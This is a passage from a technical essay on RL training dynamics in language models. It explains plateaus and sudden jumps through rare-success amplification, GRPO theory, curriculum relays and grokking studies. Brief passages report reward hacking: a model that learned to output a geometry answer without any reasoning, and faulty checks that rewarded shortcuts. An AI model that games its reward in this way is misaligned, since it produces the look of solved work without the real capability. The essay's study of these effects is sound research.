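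The jump in the table, from 1% to 90% in only seven steps, is probably steeper than in a real run, where some strings are harder than others. A higher starting rate also makes the climb gentler. Starting from 0.1%, with the same total of 450 steps, the rise from 1% to 90% would take about 60 steps. The width of a jump relative to the length of its plateau is therefore a clue to how rare successes were at the start, but a weak one if the puzzles differ a lot in difficulty.

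Luck also affects when the jump happens, because the length of the plateau depends on a few early successes. With the numbers in the table, random variation in when those successes arrive would give the jump's timing a standard deviation of about 55 steps, so two runs that differ only in their random seed could easily jump 80 steps apart.

### How a warm-up could shorten the wait

In the toy model, the wait is inversely proportional to the initial success rate, p₀. If the untrained model solved HAS puzzles at a rate of 0.001% and the warm-up raised this to 0.01%, then the warm-up cut the wait from about 4,500 steps to 450. At the reported speed of 1,000 steps in three days, 4,500 steps would take nearly two weeks. With an initial success rate of 0.0001%, the wait would be 45,000 steps, or more than four months.

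With a success rate of 0.001%, the base model would have an 88% chance of failing all 12,800 test attempts, so the evaluation couldn't have reliably distinguished it from a model that never succeeds.

The warm-up might have worked in this way without teaching the complete method. Per-test training reinforces programs that handle more tapes correctly, and if a correct program needs several parts, making each part more common makes the full combination more common. Suppose a correct program needs five independent choices, each of which the model makes correctly 10% of the time. The model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. Raising each choice to 16% makes it succeed about once in 10,000, ten times as often. The per-test score would improve modestly, and the full-pass rate would still look like zero.

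Reflection AI raised a starting rate more directly. The developers wanted RL to teach their Beam model to decline questions it couldn't answer, but the model rarely declined anything. They reasoned that their RL stage could reinforce refusals only if the model already produced some, so they first trained it to imitate answers from an earlier version of Beam that had already trained on the task. About two-thirds of these answers were refusals. They then chose questions on which 16 sampled responses earned different rewards, so that GRPO would have something to compare. The later rise in refusals came from reinforcing behaviour the model had learned by imitation, so it wasn't a discovery. The warm-up in the HAS run may also have raised the starting rate, although no one supplied correct programs to imitate.

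The warm-up may also have changed c. In the Beam project, the rewritten examples sped up RL without improving the starting score. Per-test training could have had a similar effect, for instance by making the model's programs more regular, so that a success on one string carried over better to another. The length of the plateau depends on the product of c and p₀, so we can't tell from it which of the two the warm-up improved.

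### Mroueh's recursion: a jump with almost no wait

Mroueh's analysis of GRPO also follows a single success probability, but it gives a different curve. It assumes that

- each round of training finds the best possible policy for the current objective, without the limits of a real network;
- the algorithm knows the exact success probability, as if it had infinitely many rollouts;
- there is no clipping, the mechanism that limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability;
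- a KL penalty of strength β ties every round to the same reference model, which has a success rate p_ref above zero.

Under these assumptions, the success rate after round n is

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p_ref)/p_ref) × exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)))),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed point of this recursion is a rate that a further round would leave unchanged, and Mroueh proves that every fixed point is higher than p_ref. Reaching one is a separate matter. Mroueh proves convergence only when the run starts close enough to the fixed point and the penalty meets a further condition.

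In most of Mroueh's simulations, the success rate makes what the paper calls a "sharp transition" to 1 or to a fixed point, with no long plateau beforehand. With β = 5, ε = 0.00001 and a starting rate of 0.01%, the formula gives more than 99.9% after one round. With the same β and a starting rate of 0.1%, it gives 35%, then 0.15%, then 14%, and keeps swinging. Mroueh also notes this failure to converge.

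Starting with a success rate ten times lower therefore gives a better result. This surprising outcome follows from the second assumption. With exact probabilities, a success at a rate of 0.01% gets an advantage of about 100, whereas in a group of 16 the highest possible advantage is 3.87, however rare the success is. Infinite groups never miss a success, and they give rarer successes larger advantages without a cap, so the success rate in the recursion rises without a delay.

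The difference remains when the toy model uses infinitely large groups but still takes small steps. Its growth rate at low p is then η·p^1.5, and the wait from a success rate of 0.01% is 13 times shorter than with groups of 16. Much of the plateau in a GRPO run may therefore come from sampling too few attempts at a time to include rare successes.

Mroueh's recursion cannot be used to determine what happened in the HAS run, because that run had no KL penalty and the 450 steps on its plot are small updates, whereas each "round" in the theory is a complete optimisation. The abrupt rises in Mroueh's simulations and in the HAS plot are therefore on different time scales.

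Mroueh also tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the GSM8K word problems. Average accuracy on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% during one pass through the training data. Among a few randomly chosen questions, some success rates climbed quickly and others fluctuated. Rates that started at zero hardly moved. Mroueh counts this as a successful prediction because the recursion stays at zero if it starts there. But Mroueh measured each rate with 50 samples, and 50 failures rule out only rates above about 5.8%. Under the toy model, a question with a true starting rate of 0.01% would also show almost no change over a short run.

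### How traits spread during training

Another group of theories covers any trait of a model's attempts, whether or not it helps solve the task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers developed it mainly to find out why misaligned traits spread, and tested it on different RL pipelines and models. It is designed to explain what drives changes in a trait's rate, rather than whether those changes are abrupt.

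An older equation from evolutionary biology shows why the two questions come apart. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to a small simulation of RL with a finite set of prompts and possible actions. Each action has a trait score s, which stays the same throughout training. The average trait level T then changes by

Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s),

where ωₜ is the factor by which an update multiplies an action's probability. The covariance is positive when training favours actions with a high trait score, and the trait spreads even if the reward never mentions it.

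Now let the trait be "uses the winning strategy", with a score of 1 or 0. The average trait level is then simply p, and the covariance works out as

p(1 − p) × (ω for the strategy − ω for everything else).

If the difference in brackets stays constant, the strategy spreads along a smooth S-shaped curve. If the difference grows in proportion to p, as it does in the toy model, the result is a long plateau followed by a jump. The Price equation holds in both cases because it is an accounting identity. Predicting an abrupt rise requires a further assumption about how selection depends on how common the strategy already is.

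"Rich-get-richer" describes that assumption well. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase for one of three ideas it illustrates with its own toy model of how a model's state before RL affects the outcome. Behaviours that start out common produce more rewarded attempts and pull further ahead. This works against a rare strategy as long as a more common one also earns reward. In the HAS run after the switch, no wrong program earned anything, so the rare strategy did not have to compete with a more common one and only had to turn up often enough to be amplified.

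In the simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking*, changing how the trait relates to the actions while keeping the rewards fixed changes how the trait spreads but leaves the reward curve identical. A plot of the full-pass rate therefore cannot show which features of the model's programs became more common as the rate rose.

### What amplification predicts

The curve alone can't distinguish amplification from a sudden discovery, but the toy model makes four predictions that an experimenter can check.

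1. **The success rate rises throughout the plateau.** On a logarithmic axis, the flat line should slope upwards from the beginning, slowly at first. With the numbers used for the HAS table, the first three quarters of the 450 steps would contain about 10, 14 and 24 successful attempts. A plot of the average reward would hide these, but the training logs would not. The counts are small enough for chance to blur the first two, so a convincing test needs extra samples from saved checkpoints.

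2. **The wait grows roughly as 1/p₀.** A model that starts with ten times fewer successes should wait about ten times as long, or about three times as long if an adaptive optimiser changes the growth to p^1.5. The short plateau of Qwen2-7B, which already produced its film quotation in 3.5% of attempts and took off after about 40 steps, at least points in the right direction. A proper test would vary p₀ in copies of one model and leave everything else alone.

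3. **More rollouts per problem shorten the plateau.** With GRPO, c is proportional to √(G − 1), so going from 16 to 64 rollouts should roughly halve the number of steps. It also quadruples the cost of each step, so the total number of attempts doubles. This prediction depends on dividing by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the mean, c is η(G − 1)/G, and larger groups make the wait less erratic but barely shorten it.

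4. **The rare early successes already use the final method.** Amplification makes an existing kind of solution more common, so a correct program from step 50 should work in much the same way as one from step 600. For HAS, it should already send the robot back to the right node after a failed match. If the early successes instead got through the tests by luck or with a clumsy list of special cases, and the fallback construction appeared only just before the jump, the toy model would be wrong about the most important part. Reading the programs would be enough to find out, and the runs with experience replay had to save their successful attempts anyway.

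## How progress on easier problems produces the same curve

Amplification needs at least an occasional success on the hard problem itself. When the training set mixes difficulty levels, the same flat line and sudden rise can also occur because the model practises a skill on easier problems, where it earns rewards. The hard problems need so many correct uses of that skill in a row that the improvement doesn't show in the model's results on them until late in training.

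### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Correct steps out of 20, on average | 5-step problems solved | 20-step problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 17% | 0.08% |
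| 0.9 | 18 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 95% | 82% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.5 to 0.7 makes success on the 20-step problem more than 800 times as likely, but the increase would be too small to see on a plot from 0 to 100%. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99, a change less than half as large, adds 70 percentage points to the success rate. If the accuracy per step rose from 0.5 to 0.99 at a constant pace, the model would solve fewer than 1% of the 20-step problems for the first 60% of that time.

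*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model with accuracy p per step has an even chance of finishing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake, but neither is true of real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

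The decline came partly from the conversation getting longer. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, although models that reason at length before answering did not. With an all-or-nothing score, this second effect matters only if the model can still recover from a mistake, since otherwise the first one already rules out the reward. The formula therefore predicts the shape of the curve well, but not the exact success rate on a long task.

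### All-or-nothing scores

The same arithmetic is central to an older debate about "emergent abilities", which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came mostly from how answers were scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its score for an exact match on L tokens follows p^L, which seems to jump when a larger model has a slightly higher p. The number of wrong tokens, roughly L(1 − p), changes smoothly with the same improvement.

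"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. Counting the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, turned the sharp rise in scores with model size into a gradual one. With more test problems, every model in the family scored above chance, so the apparent zeros had been small success rates. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics that give no partial credit.

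A smoother metric can reveal gradual progress behind some jumps, but other jumps remain. According to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), continuous scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks also begin to improve only after the pretraining loss falls below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shift abruptly at the same point in training.

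The choice of score matters more in RL than it did for Schaeffer and colleagues, who rescored fixed answers, because in RL the model also learns from the score. With a full-pass reward, a score near zero gives the model almost no training signal. Its accuracy per step is then unlikely to rise during the plateau unless the signal comes from somewhere else, such as easier problems in the same training set.

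### Looking inside a plateau

Researchers had already found hidden progress in delayed generalisation, the older kind of grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. They found that the trained network placed each number on a circle and added by rotating. It used five frequencies, each a different way of wrapping the numbers around the circle.

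This gave them two *progress measures*, an idea that they credit to earlier work by Barak and colleagues. One is the network's error when only the five frequencies remain in its output. The other is its error on the training data after removing just those frequencies, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Applied to earlier checkpoints, the measures divide training into three periods:

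| Training epochs | What changes inside the network | Error on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | The network memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation method forms and gradually takes over | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution | Drops suddenly |

The method was in place well before the jump. The error on unseen pairs stayed high because the memorised solution was still interfering.

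The third period has no obvious counterpart in RL, where there is no memorised solution to remove. Copying the approach would also be difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier points in training, and that grokking in small networks is still the most complete demonstration of the approach. Nanda and colleagues could explain the plateau afterwards, but they could not predict when it would end.

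The timing can also vary widely between runs. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the modular addition experiment with 40 random seeds, and some runs converged thousands of epochs before others. Small changes that stabilise training, such as adding normalisation layers, greatly shortened the delay, so a long plateau is not necessarily a property of the task.

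For RL, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that doesn't require understanding the finished mechanism. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same 1,024 problems for ten steps and examined its failed attempts. On problems it was about to solve, the model tended to be less certain of its next token near the start of a failed attempt than later in it. This pattern was weaker on problems that stayed unsolved. Both groups of failures received zero reward, so the reward alone could not distinguish them.

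It is less clear whether this measures progress. Zhu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 64 attempts was correct. In the better of two continuations from the same checkpoint, 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, but 116 went the other way. A problem with a constant success rate of 1% would count as solved in about half of these checks, so many of the changes were probably due to chance. Early uncertainty may just identify problems that the model could already solve occasionally. It still seems useful, since a training method that uses it to rank failures raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 by 10 points, or three of the contest's 30 problems.

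### Finding the next instruction

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that practice on easier problems can drive hidden progress on harder ones. Their paper has appeared as *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence* and as *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, the title under which the Manufactoria section mentioned it. The proof concerns a very small transformer and a task that works like following a list of moves on a puzzle cube:

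1. The puzzle has d possible states. The model gets a starting state and L instructions, each of which turns any state into another, and must work out the final state. The order of the instructions matters.
2. Each instruction has a label, and so does each slot in the answer. A fixed pairing of labels, which the model doesn't know, determines which instruction belongs to which slot.
3. At every step, the model has to find the instruction for the current slot and apply it to the current state.
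4. The reward is 1 if the final state is correct and 0 otherwise.

The network's MLP applies an instruction to a state. Huang and colleagues assume it already does this almost perfectly, and they keep it frozen. RL trains only the attention, which has to select the right instruction. Before training, the attention weights all L instructions equally, so the MLP receives a blend of them. A one-step problem has only one instruction, so the model solves it from the start. Longer problems are hard only because the attention hasn't yet learned to select the next instruction.

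A constant, C_B, describes how strongly the frozen MLP responds to an instruction, and it determines how long a problem can be before the blend becomes useless. If the attention gives the right instruction a share a of its weight, the correct next state gets a weight of about d^(C_B·a), while most of the other d states get a weight of about 1. When attention is spread evenly, a = 1/L, so the instructions stand out from the other states only if L is less than about C_B.

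Huang and colleagues prove that RL learns problems of up to C_B steps. For problems longer than 2C_B steps, the signal at the start of training is exponentially small in L, even though the reward isn't zero. The model ends in the correct state by luck about once in d attempts, but through wrong steps, so reinforcing these attempts doesn't teach it to find the right instruction. In the toy model of rare successes, by contrast, every success uses the winning strategy. Training on worked solutions, with a correction at every step, doesn't have this problem.

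### How the training signal depends on length

Let D be the per-step margin, which is the probability of the correct next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. Once the attention clearly favours the right instruction, Huang and colleagues show that

success rate ≈ 1/d + (1 − 1/d) × D^L,

training signal ∝ D^L × (1 − D).

When d is large, the success rate is roughly D^L, the same compounding as before. The training signal is the slope along which an update increases the attention on the right instruction. It is tiny when D^L is small, because the model almost never solves the problem, and when D is close to 1, because little is left to improve. Ordinary calculus suggests this form, but proving it rigorously requires ruling out contributions from wrong steps that happen to cancel, which takes Fourier analysis on groups.

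| D | Signal from 5 steps | Signal from 15 steps | Signal from 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.050 | 0.0014 | 0.00000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At D = 0.7, the model learns almost entirely from the 5-step problems. This improves the same attention that the longer problems use, so by D = 0.9 the model also learns from the 15-step problems, and later from the 45-step ones. Early on, the reward on 45-step problems is almost zero, even though the model is getting better at them.

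The table makes the handover look easier than it is, because it uses the same D for every length. D is lower on long problems because their prompts contain more wrong instructions for the attention to spread over. If the next problems are much longer, the model may solve the short ones almost perfectly, and so get little more signal from them, before it starts learning from the long ones.

### Two theorems about difficulty gaps

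In the formal version, training mixes problems of several lengths in equal shares. The shortest length is C_B, and each length is R times the one before, up to L_max. Huang and colleagues call a length "visible" once the model solves 1% of its problems and "mastered" once it solves 99%. The step size is η, and "about" means up to constant and logarithmic factors.

**Wide gaps.** If R grows without limit as d grows (but stays below L_max/(2C_B)), the wait between mastering one length and seeing visible success on the next is about

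(L_max/η) × d^(C_B − 1).

After that, the model masters the new length L within about (L_max/η) × L steps. For large d, this is far shorter than the wait before it, so the curve is a plateau followed by a jump.

**Narrow gaps.** If R is at least 2 but stays below a fixed constant, the wait is at most about

(L_max/η) × d^(C_B·R/(C_B + R) − 1),

with the same limit on the rise that follows. Huang and colleagues call this a relay, because the next length starts to contribute before the previous one has run out of signal.

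For C_B = 10, the exponent of d is 9 with wide gaps, 4 with R = 10 and only 0.67 with R = 2. Because d is large, lowering the exponent this much greatly shortens training, and the extra lengths add little time in comparison.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. The longer problems become useful when the right instruction's share of attention on them reaches about 1/C_B. By then, its share on problems R times shorter is about R/(R + C_B), because fewer wrong instructions compete with it. Substituting this share for a in the weight d^(C_B·a) gives an error rate of about d^(1 − C_B·R/(R + C_B)) on the shorter problems. This error rate is the only signal left, and the wait is inversely proportional to it. As R grows, the wait's exponent approaches C_B − 1, as in the first theorem.

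During the plateau, then, the model is still learning from its last few mistakes on problems it has already mastered. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that repeatedly removes problems the model has come to solve too often. This saves computation when slightly harder problems are available. But if the next problems are much harder, the theory implies that the same filter could remove the only remaining source of progress.

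The theorems describe the limit of very large d and use the exact average update, as if every training step included infinitely many attempts. They therefore can't predict how many steps a real run will take.

### Dials and long multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small network with 96 states, which behave like positions on a dial. Each instruction turns the dial by some amount. They trained the network to carry out single turns, froze that part, and then used RL to train the attention:

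| Lengths in training | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 only | – | Nearly perfect |
| 15 only, or 45 only | – | Almost flat |
| 5, 15 and 45 | 3 | Progress passes from shorter to longer problems |
| 5 and 35 | 7 | Length 35 stays near zero to the end |

The narrow-gap run got further even though its longest problems had 45 steps instead of 35, so the result isn't simply due to easier targets. The dial differs from the theory in that turns give the same result in any order, so a model could get the right answer by using every instruction once in the wrong order. If it picked instructions at random, this would happen in 3.8% of attempts at length 5 but only about three in a million at length 15, so the shortcut can't explain much.

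They then trained two language models to multiply whole numbers with the same number of digits, using GRPO with 8 rollouts per problem and a reward only for the exact product. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 3-digit or 4-digit numbers alone, it passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps and also improved on neighbouring lengths. When they trained it on 5-digit numbers alone, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply 4-, 5- and 6-digit numbers when trained on each length alone, and its skill carried over to numbers of up to 9 digits.

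For the main comparison, each model trained on a mixture with narrow gaps and another with wide gaps:

| Model | Digits in training | Hardest level after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Above zero |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3, 6, 9 | Zero |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, 6, 10 | Above zero |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, 10, 18 | Zero |

With narrow gaps, success spread from each level to the next. With wide gaps, success at the hardest level stayed at zero, so these runs show a plateau at that level but not the jump that should end it. Huang and colleagues describe delayed jumps in the wide-gap runs, which must have happened at the middle level (6 digits for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one). They don't say how long the delays were, so the runs support the theory's order of events more than its account of the timing. With 200 test problems per length, the zeros rule out only success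 rates above about 1.5%.

The smaller model gives cleaner evidence because both of its mixtures end at 9 digits. In the successful run, only one problem in seven had 9 digits, compared with one in three in the failed run. The model made more progress on 9-digit multiplication with fewer 9-digit problems because it also practised the lengths in between. The larger model's two mixtures end at 10 and 18 digits, so its score of zero at 18 digits may be partly due to the much harder target.

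The size of the gap doesn't fully explain the results, though. Long multiplication of two N-digit numbers takes N² single-digit products, so going from 4 to 6 digits and going from 6 to 9 digits both multiply the work by 2.25. Yet the larger model managed to go from 4 to 6 digits, while the smaller model failed to go from 6 to 9. The smaller model may have needed more time, since it first had to get from 3 to 6 digits, which quadruples the work per problem. Or the same increase in work may be harder for some models than for others.

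### When easier problems get in the way

In the theory, every problem uses the same attention, so practice on a short problem can only help with a long one. Mathematics problems have much less in common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, most of which it could not solve at first, then repeated the run with 256 easier problems added, which the model solved in about 30% of attempts. With the easier problems added, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but its performance then levelled off below that of the run on hard problems alone. Adding problems with a success rate of about 60% worked even less well.

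Huang and colleagues' theory would predict slow progress here, because there was nothing between the 30% problems and the hard ones. It doesn't explain why training on the mixture worked worse than training with no easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, which *Ray Interference* (2019) identified as a cause of plateaus in other kinds of RL. Different tasks pull the same network in different directions, and the model gets most of its training signal from the tasks it already solves. As it improves on those, they dominate the updates even more, and the other tasks stall.

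Qu and colleagues also reduced the problem to one easy and one hard question. When they trained on the hard question alone, the reward often stayed at zero until the model happened to succeed once, and then rose quickly, as expected from amplification. Adding an unrelated easy question stalled progress on the hard one. A closely related easy question did less harm, but Qu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it sped up learning compared with training on the hard question alone.

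These results fit what happened in Manufactoria, where practice on REGEX puzzles led to success on HAS but practice on COMPR puzzles did not. They also make it harder to use the theory to plan training. Sun and colleagues note that a large mixed collection doesn't always contain a natural path from easy to hard. With numbers, adding a digit is an obvious next level, but most programming and mathematics problems have no such scale.

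A plateau in a mixed training set can also have more ordinary causes. The ZAYA1 developers usually traced theirs to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible with the number of attempts they could run, or faulty checks that rewarded a shortcut. The first two correspond to the two ends of D^L(1 − D), where the signal vanishes. Faulty checks have nothing to do with difficulty, so they are worth ruling out before adding intermediate problems.

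### Does the theory fit the HAS run?

Huang and colleagues cite the HAS curve as an example of the pattern they explain, but that run doesn't fit their set-up well. The model still failed almost every HAS puzzle after the warm-up, so there was no mastered level to supply a signal during the plateau. The strings in the puzzles do vary in length, but only from three to five letters, and the theory predicts a relay when the gap is that narrow.

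The same process may still have happened on a smaller scale. The few early successes may have been mostly on three-letter strings, and practice on those may have improved the fallbacks that longer strings need. If so, the success rate for three-letter strings should have risen well before the rate for five-letter strings. If the rates for all lengths rose together, the simpler explanation would be that training amplified one shared construction. Splitting the logged attempts by string length would be enough to check.

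The theory also assumes that the model can already carry out each single step, so it explains only how RL teaches a model to combine them. If the base model lacks a step, no spacing of problem lengths will teach it that step. The assumption is reasonable for multiplication, because the language models had already seen single-digit products. It is less safe for HAS, where a single step means writing one correct branch in an unfamiliar language. Huang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, since hard problems may require rare skills that never come up in easier ones, or planning and search, which their task doesn't involve.

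## Whether the model learned a new procedure

Amplification requires a few correct attempts to start from, and the relay from easier to harder problems requires a model that can already carry out each single step. Whether the jump on HAS produced a new procedure therefore depends on what the base model could already do. Sun and colleagues published one answer from the base model and one from the trained model to the same puzzle, and comparing them shows fairly precisely which skill the base model lacked, at least in that case.

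### Two programs for BRRR

In this puzzle, the program must accept every tape that contains BRRR. The base model starts with a good plan. It proposes a finite-state machine whose states record how much of BRRR the robot's tape has matched so far, and it lists the states in a table before writing any code. The trained model proposes the same kind of machine. Their programs differ in what they do when a match breaks:

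| Matched so far | Next piece | Base model's program | Trained model's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R | Rejects | Keeps looking |
| B | B | Rejects | Stays at "B matched" |
| BR | B | Rejects | Returns to "B matched" |
| BRR | B | Rejects | Returns to "B matched" |

The tape BBRRR contains BRRR, starting at the second piece. In both programs, the first B moves the robot to the state for "B matched". The next piece is another B instead of the R that would continue the match. The base model's program then sends the robot to a failure state and rejects it. The trained model's program keeps the robot in the same state, because the second B could be the start of BRRR, and the three Rs then take the robot to END.

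The base model did not flag the problem. It correctly stated that its program stops at the second B of BBRR, but a few lines later, in a list of example tapes near the end of its answer, it marked BBRRR as accepted, with a walk-through that skipped the second B.

So the base model already had the idea of a state machine that tracks a partial match, but its program lacked the fallbacks for a broken match.

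The program also lacks the types that the language requires for every node. A state that reads red and blue pieces, for example, must begin with the word PULLER_RB. The base model wrote in its plan that it would use such pullers, but in the published listing its states have names and no types. The trained model's program, in the same appendix, has all its types, so the omission is probably the base model's own mistake and not a printing error. The checker would presumably fail to read the program without these types.

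This makes it less clear that the base model lacked a skill. Adding the types wouldn't fix this program, which would still reject BBRRR. But if some of the base model's other failed programs had correct fallbacks and lacked only the types, the 0% at pass@128 would partly reflect trouble with an unfamiliar notation. An experimenter could check this by automatically inserting the missing types into the failed attempts and rerunning the tests.

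A related check is to ask the base model to write the same machine in Python, a language it has seen much more of. If it writes the fallbacks correctly in Python, RL taught it to apply a method it already knew in a new language. Sun and colleagues report neither check, and we can't tell from one pair of answers how typical these mistakes are.

### Looking for the method in the base model

The simplest test is to sample the base model more, which could reveal that it already has the method. Making 1,024 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles would require 102,400 rollouts, the same number as in 133 training steps, and would take less than ten hours at the speed of the original run. If every attempt failed, the upper limit on the average success rate would fall from the present 0.023% to about 0.003%. That would still not prove that the base model lacks the method, and no amount of further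 sampling could.

Scoring a known solution can measure much lower probabilities. The experimenter takes a correct program written by the trained model and multiplies the probabilities that the base model assigns to the program's tokens. For a whole answer, this product is a poor measure of how often the base model solves the puzzle. A text of 1,000 tokens with a probability of 95% each has a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, even if the model solves the puzzle every time with different wording.

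A more useful test would score only the four branches in the table. For example, it would give the base model a correct program up to the point where state "B matched" meets another B, then measure the probability of the right next state. If that probability were 10% at each of the four branches, and the choices were independent, the model would get all four right about once in 10,000 attempts, which is often enough for training to amplify. Complete solutions would be too rare to amplify if the probability at each branch were one in a million. Sun and colleagues report no such scores. Yue and colleagues used this kind of scoring in their perplexity argument, but on two benchmark problems rather than on a task that the base model always failed.

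Reading the few correct programs from the plateau offers more direct evidence, because a reward alone doesn't show how the model earned it. If training amplified a procedure the model already had, these programs should already contain the fallbacks.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a misleading success in an experiment that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on a single hard geometry problem. The model could earn the reward by writing the answer, 40, without any reasoning. It did well on this problem, but over 58 steps its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

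Repeating the run with new random seeds would show how much luck mattered and whether separate runs arrive at the same method. If ten runs all end with the same fallback construction, something in the base model or the reward must steer them towards it. This agreement wouldn't show whether the method was new, though, because a good reward can lead every run to the same new method.

### A task where a program can check every step

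Most of these tests are easier on a task designed for them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built one from string replacement. Each of 20 letters stands for one or more short strings. In their example, a stands for qs, q for nd and s for iq. The model gets a long string and has to shrink it to a single target letter by replacing parts of it with the letters they stand for:

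ndiq → qiq → qs → a

They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of such replacements, one at a time, in both directions. They then ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for a properly formatted answer that ended in the right letter. The reward ignored whether the steps in between followed the rules, but a program could check them afterwards and sort them into four kinds:

- A *primitive* step makes one replacement, such as ndiq → qiq.
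- A *macro* step makes several replacements that build on each other, such as nds → a, which skips qs.
- A *parallel* step makes several separate replacements at once, such as ndiq → qs.
- A *spurious* step breaks the rules.

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. Answers could have at most 256 tokens. Problems above the first difficulty level were too long to solve one replacement at a time within that limit, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts.

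With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. All 32,768 attempts at the last two levels failed, which puts the average success rate there below about 0.009%. After RL on only the first three levels, the model solved problems at the fourth and fifth within 16 attempts.

The kinds of steps in successful answers changed during training. At first, most were primitive steps. Macro steps began to spread around iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered primitive steps. Parallel steps followed. By the end, most macro steps reused a shortcut that the model had used at an earlier checkpoint. These results are averages over three seeds.

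Under simple amplification, the earliest successes would already use the final method, but here they did not. The model earned its early rewards by solving easier training problems with primitive steps. The result is closer to the relay, except that the model also replaced those steps with longer ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own successful attempts and ignores the failures. Rejection fine-tuning was faster at first but levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were spurious. GRPO avoids this because it also learns from failures. Suppose that two of four attempts succeed, and that a certain false shortcut appears in one success and in both failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies the shortcut along with the rest of the successful answer. GRPO makes it less likely, since it occurs in half of the successes but in all of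 the failures. In general, GRPO favours a feature when

(share of successes with the feature) − (share of failures with the feature)

is positive. This formula ignores clipping, the KL penalty and differences between tokens.

The pretraining data also mattered. When it rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, RL never reliably produced macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues then raised the total number of shrinking steps without putting more of them in sequence, and the result hardly changed. The model apparently needed practice at taking several shrinking steps in a row before RL could compress them into one.

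The token limit weakens the claim somewhat. The pretrained model failed the hardest problems partly because the long solution didn't fit, and Abdulsalam and colleagues don't report how it would do with a higher limit. RL added a shorter way to solve these problems. The training runs sampled only from the five most likely tokens at every point, so each token of a shortcut must have been among those five when the shortcut first appeared. Still, the pretrained model never combined enough shortcuts to solve a problem at the top two levels, while the trained model did so routinely.

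### The same shortcuts in a larger model

In this string task, a macro could be just a memorised pair of strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, where the model has to simplify a chain of gates within 128 tokens. They gave the gates meaningless names and taught the model to eliminate one gate at a time, but not to combine eliminations. They tested it on four levels of 40 problems, with each level requiring more compression than the last. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the four levels, with 16 attempts per problem. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts. Every successful answer after GRPO passed a check of all its steps.

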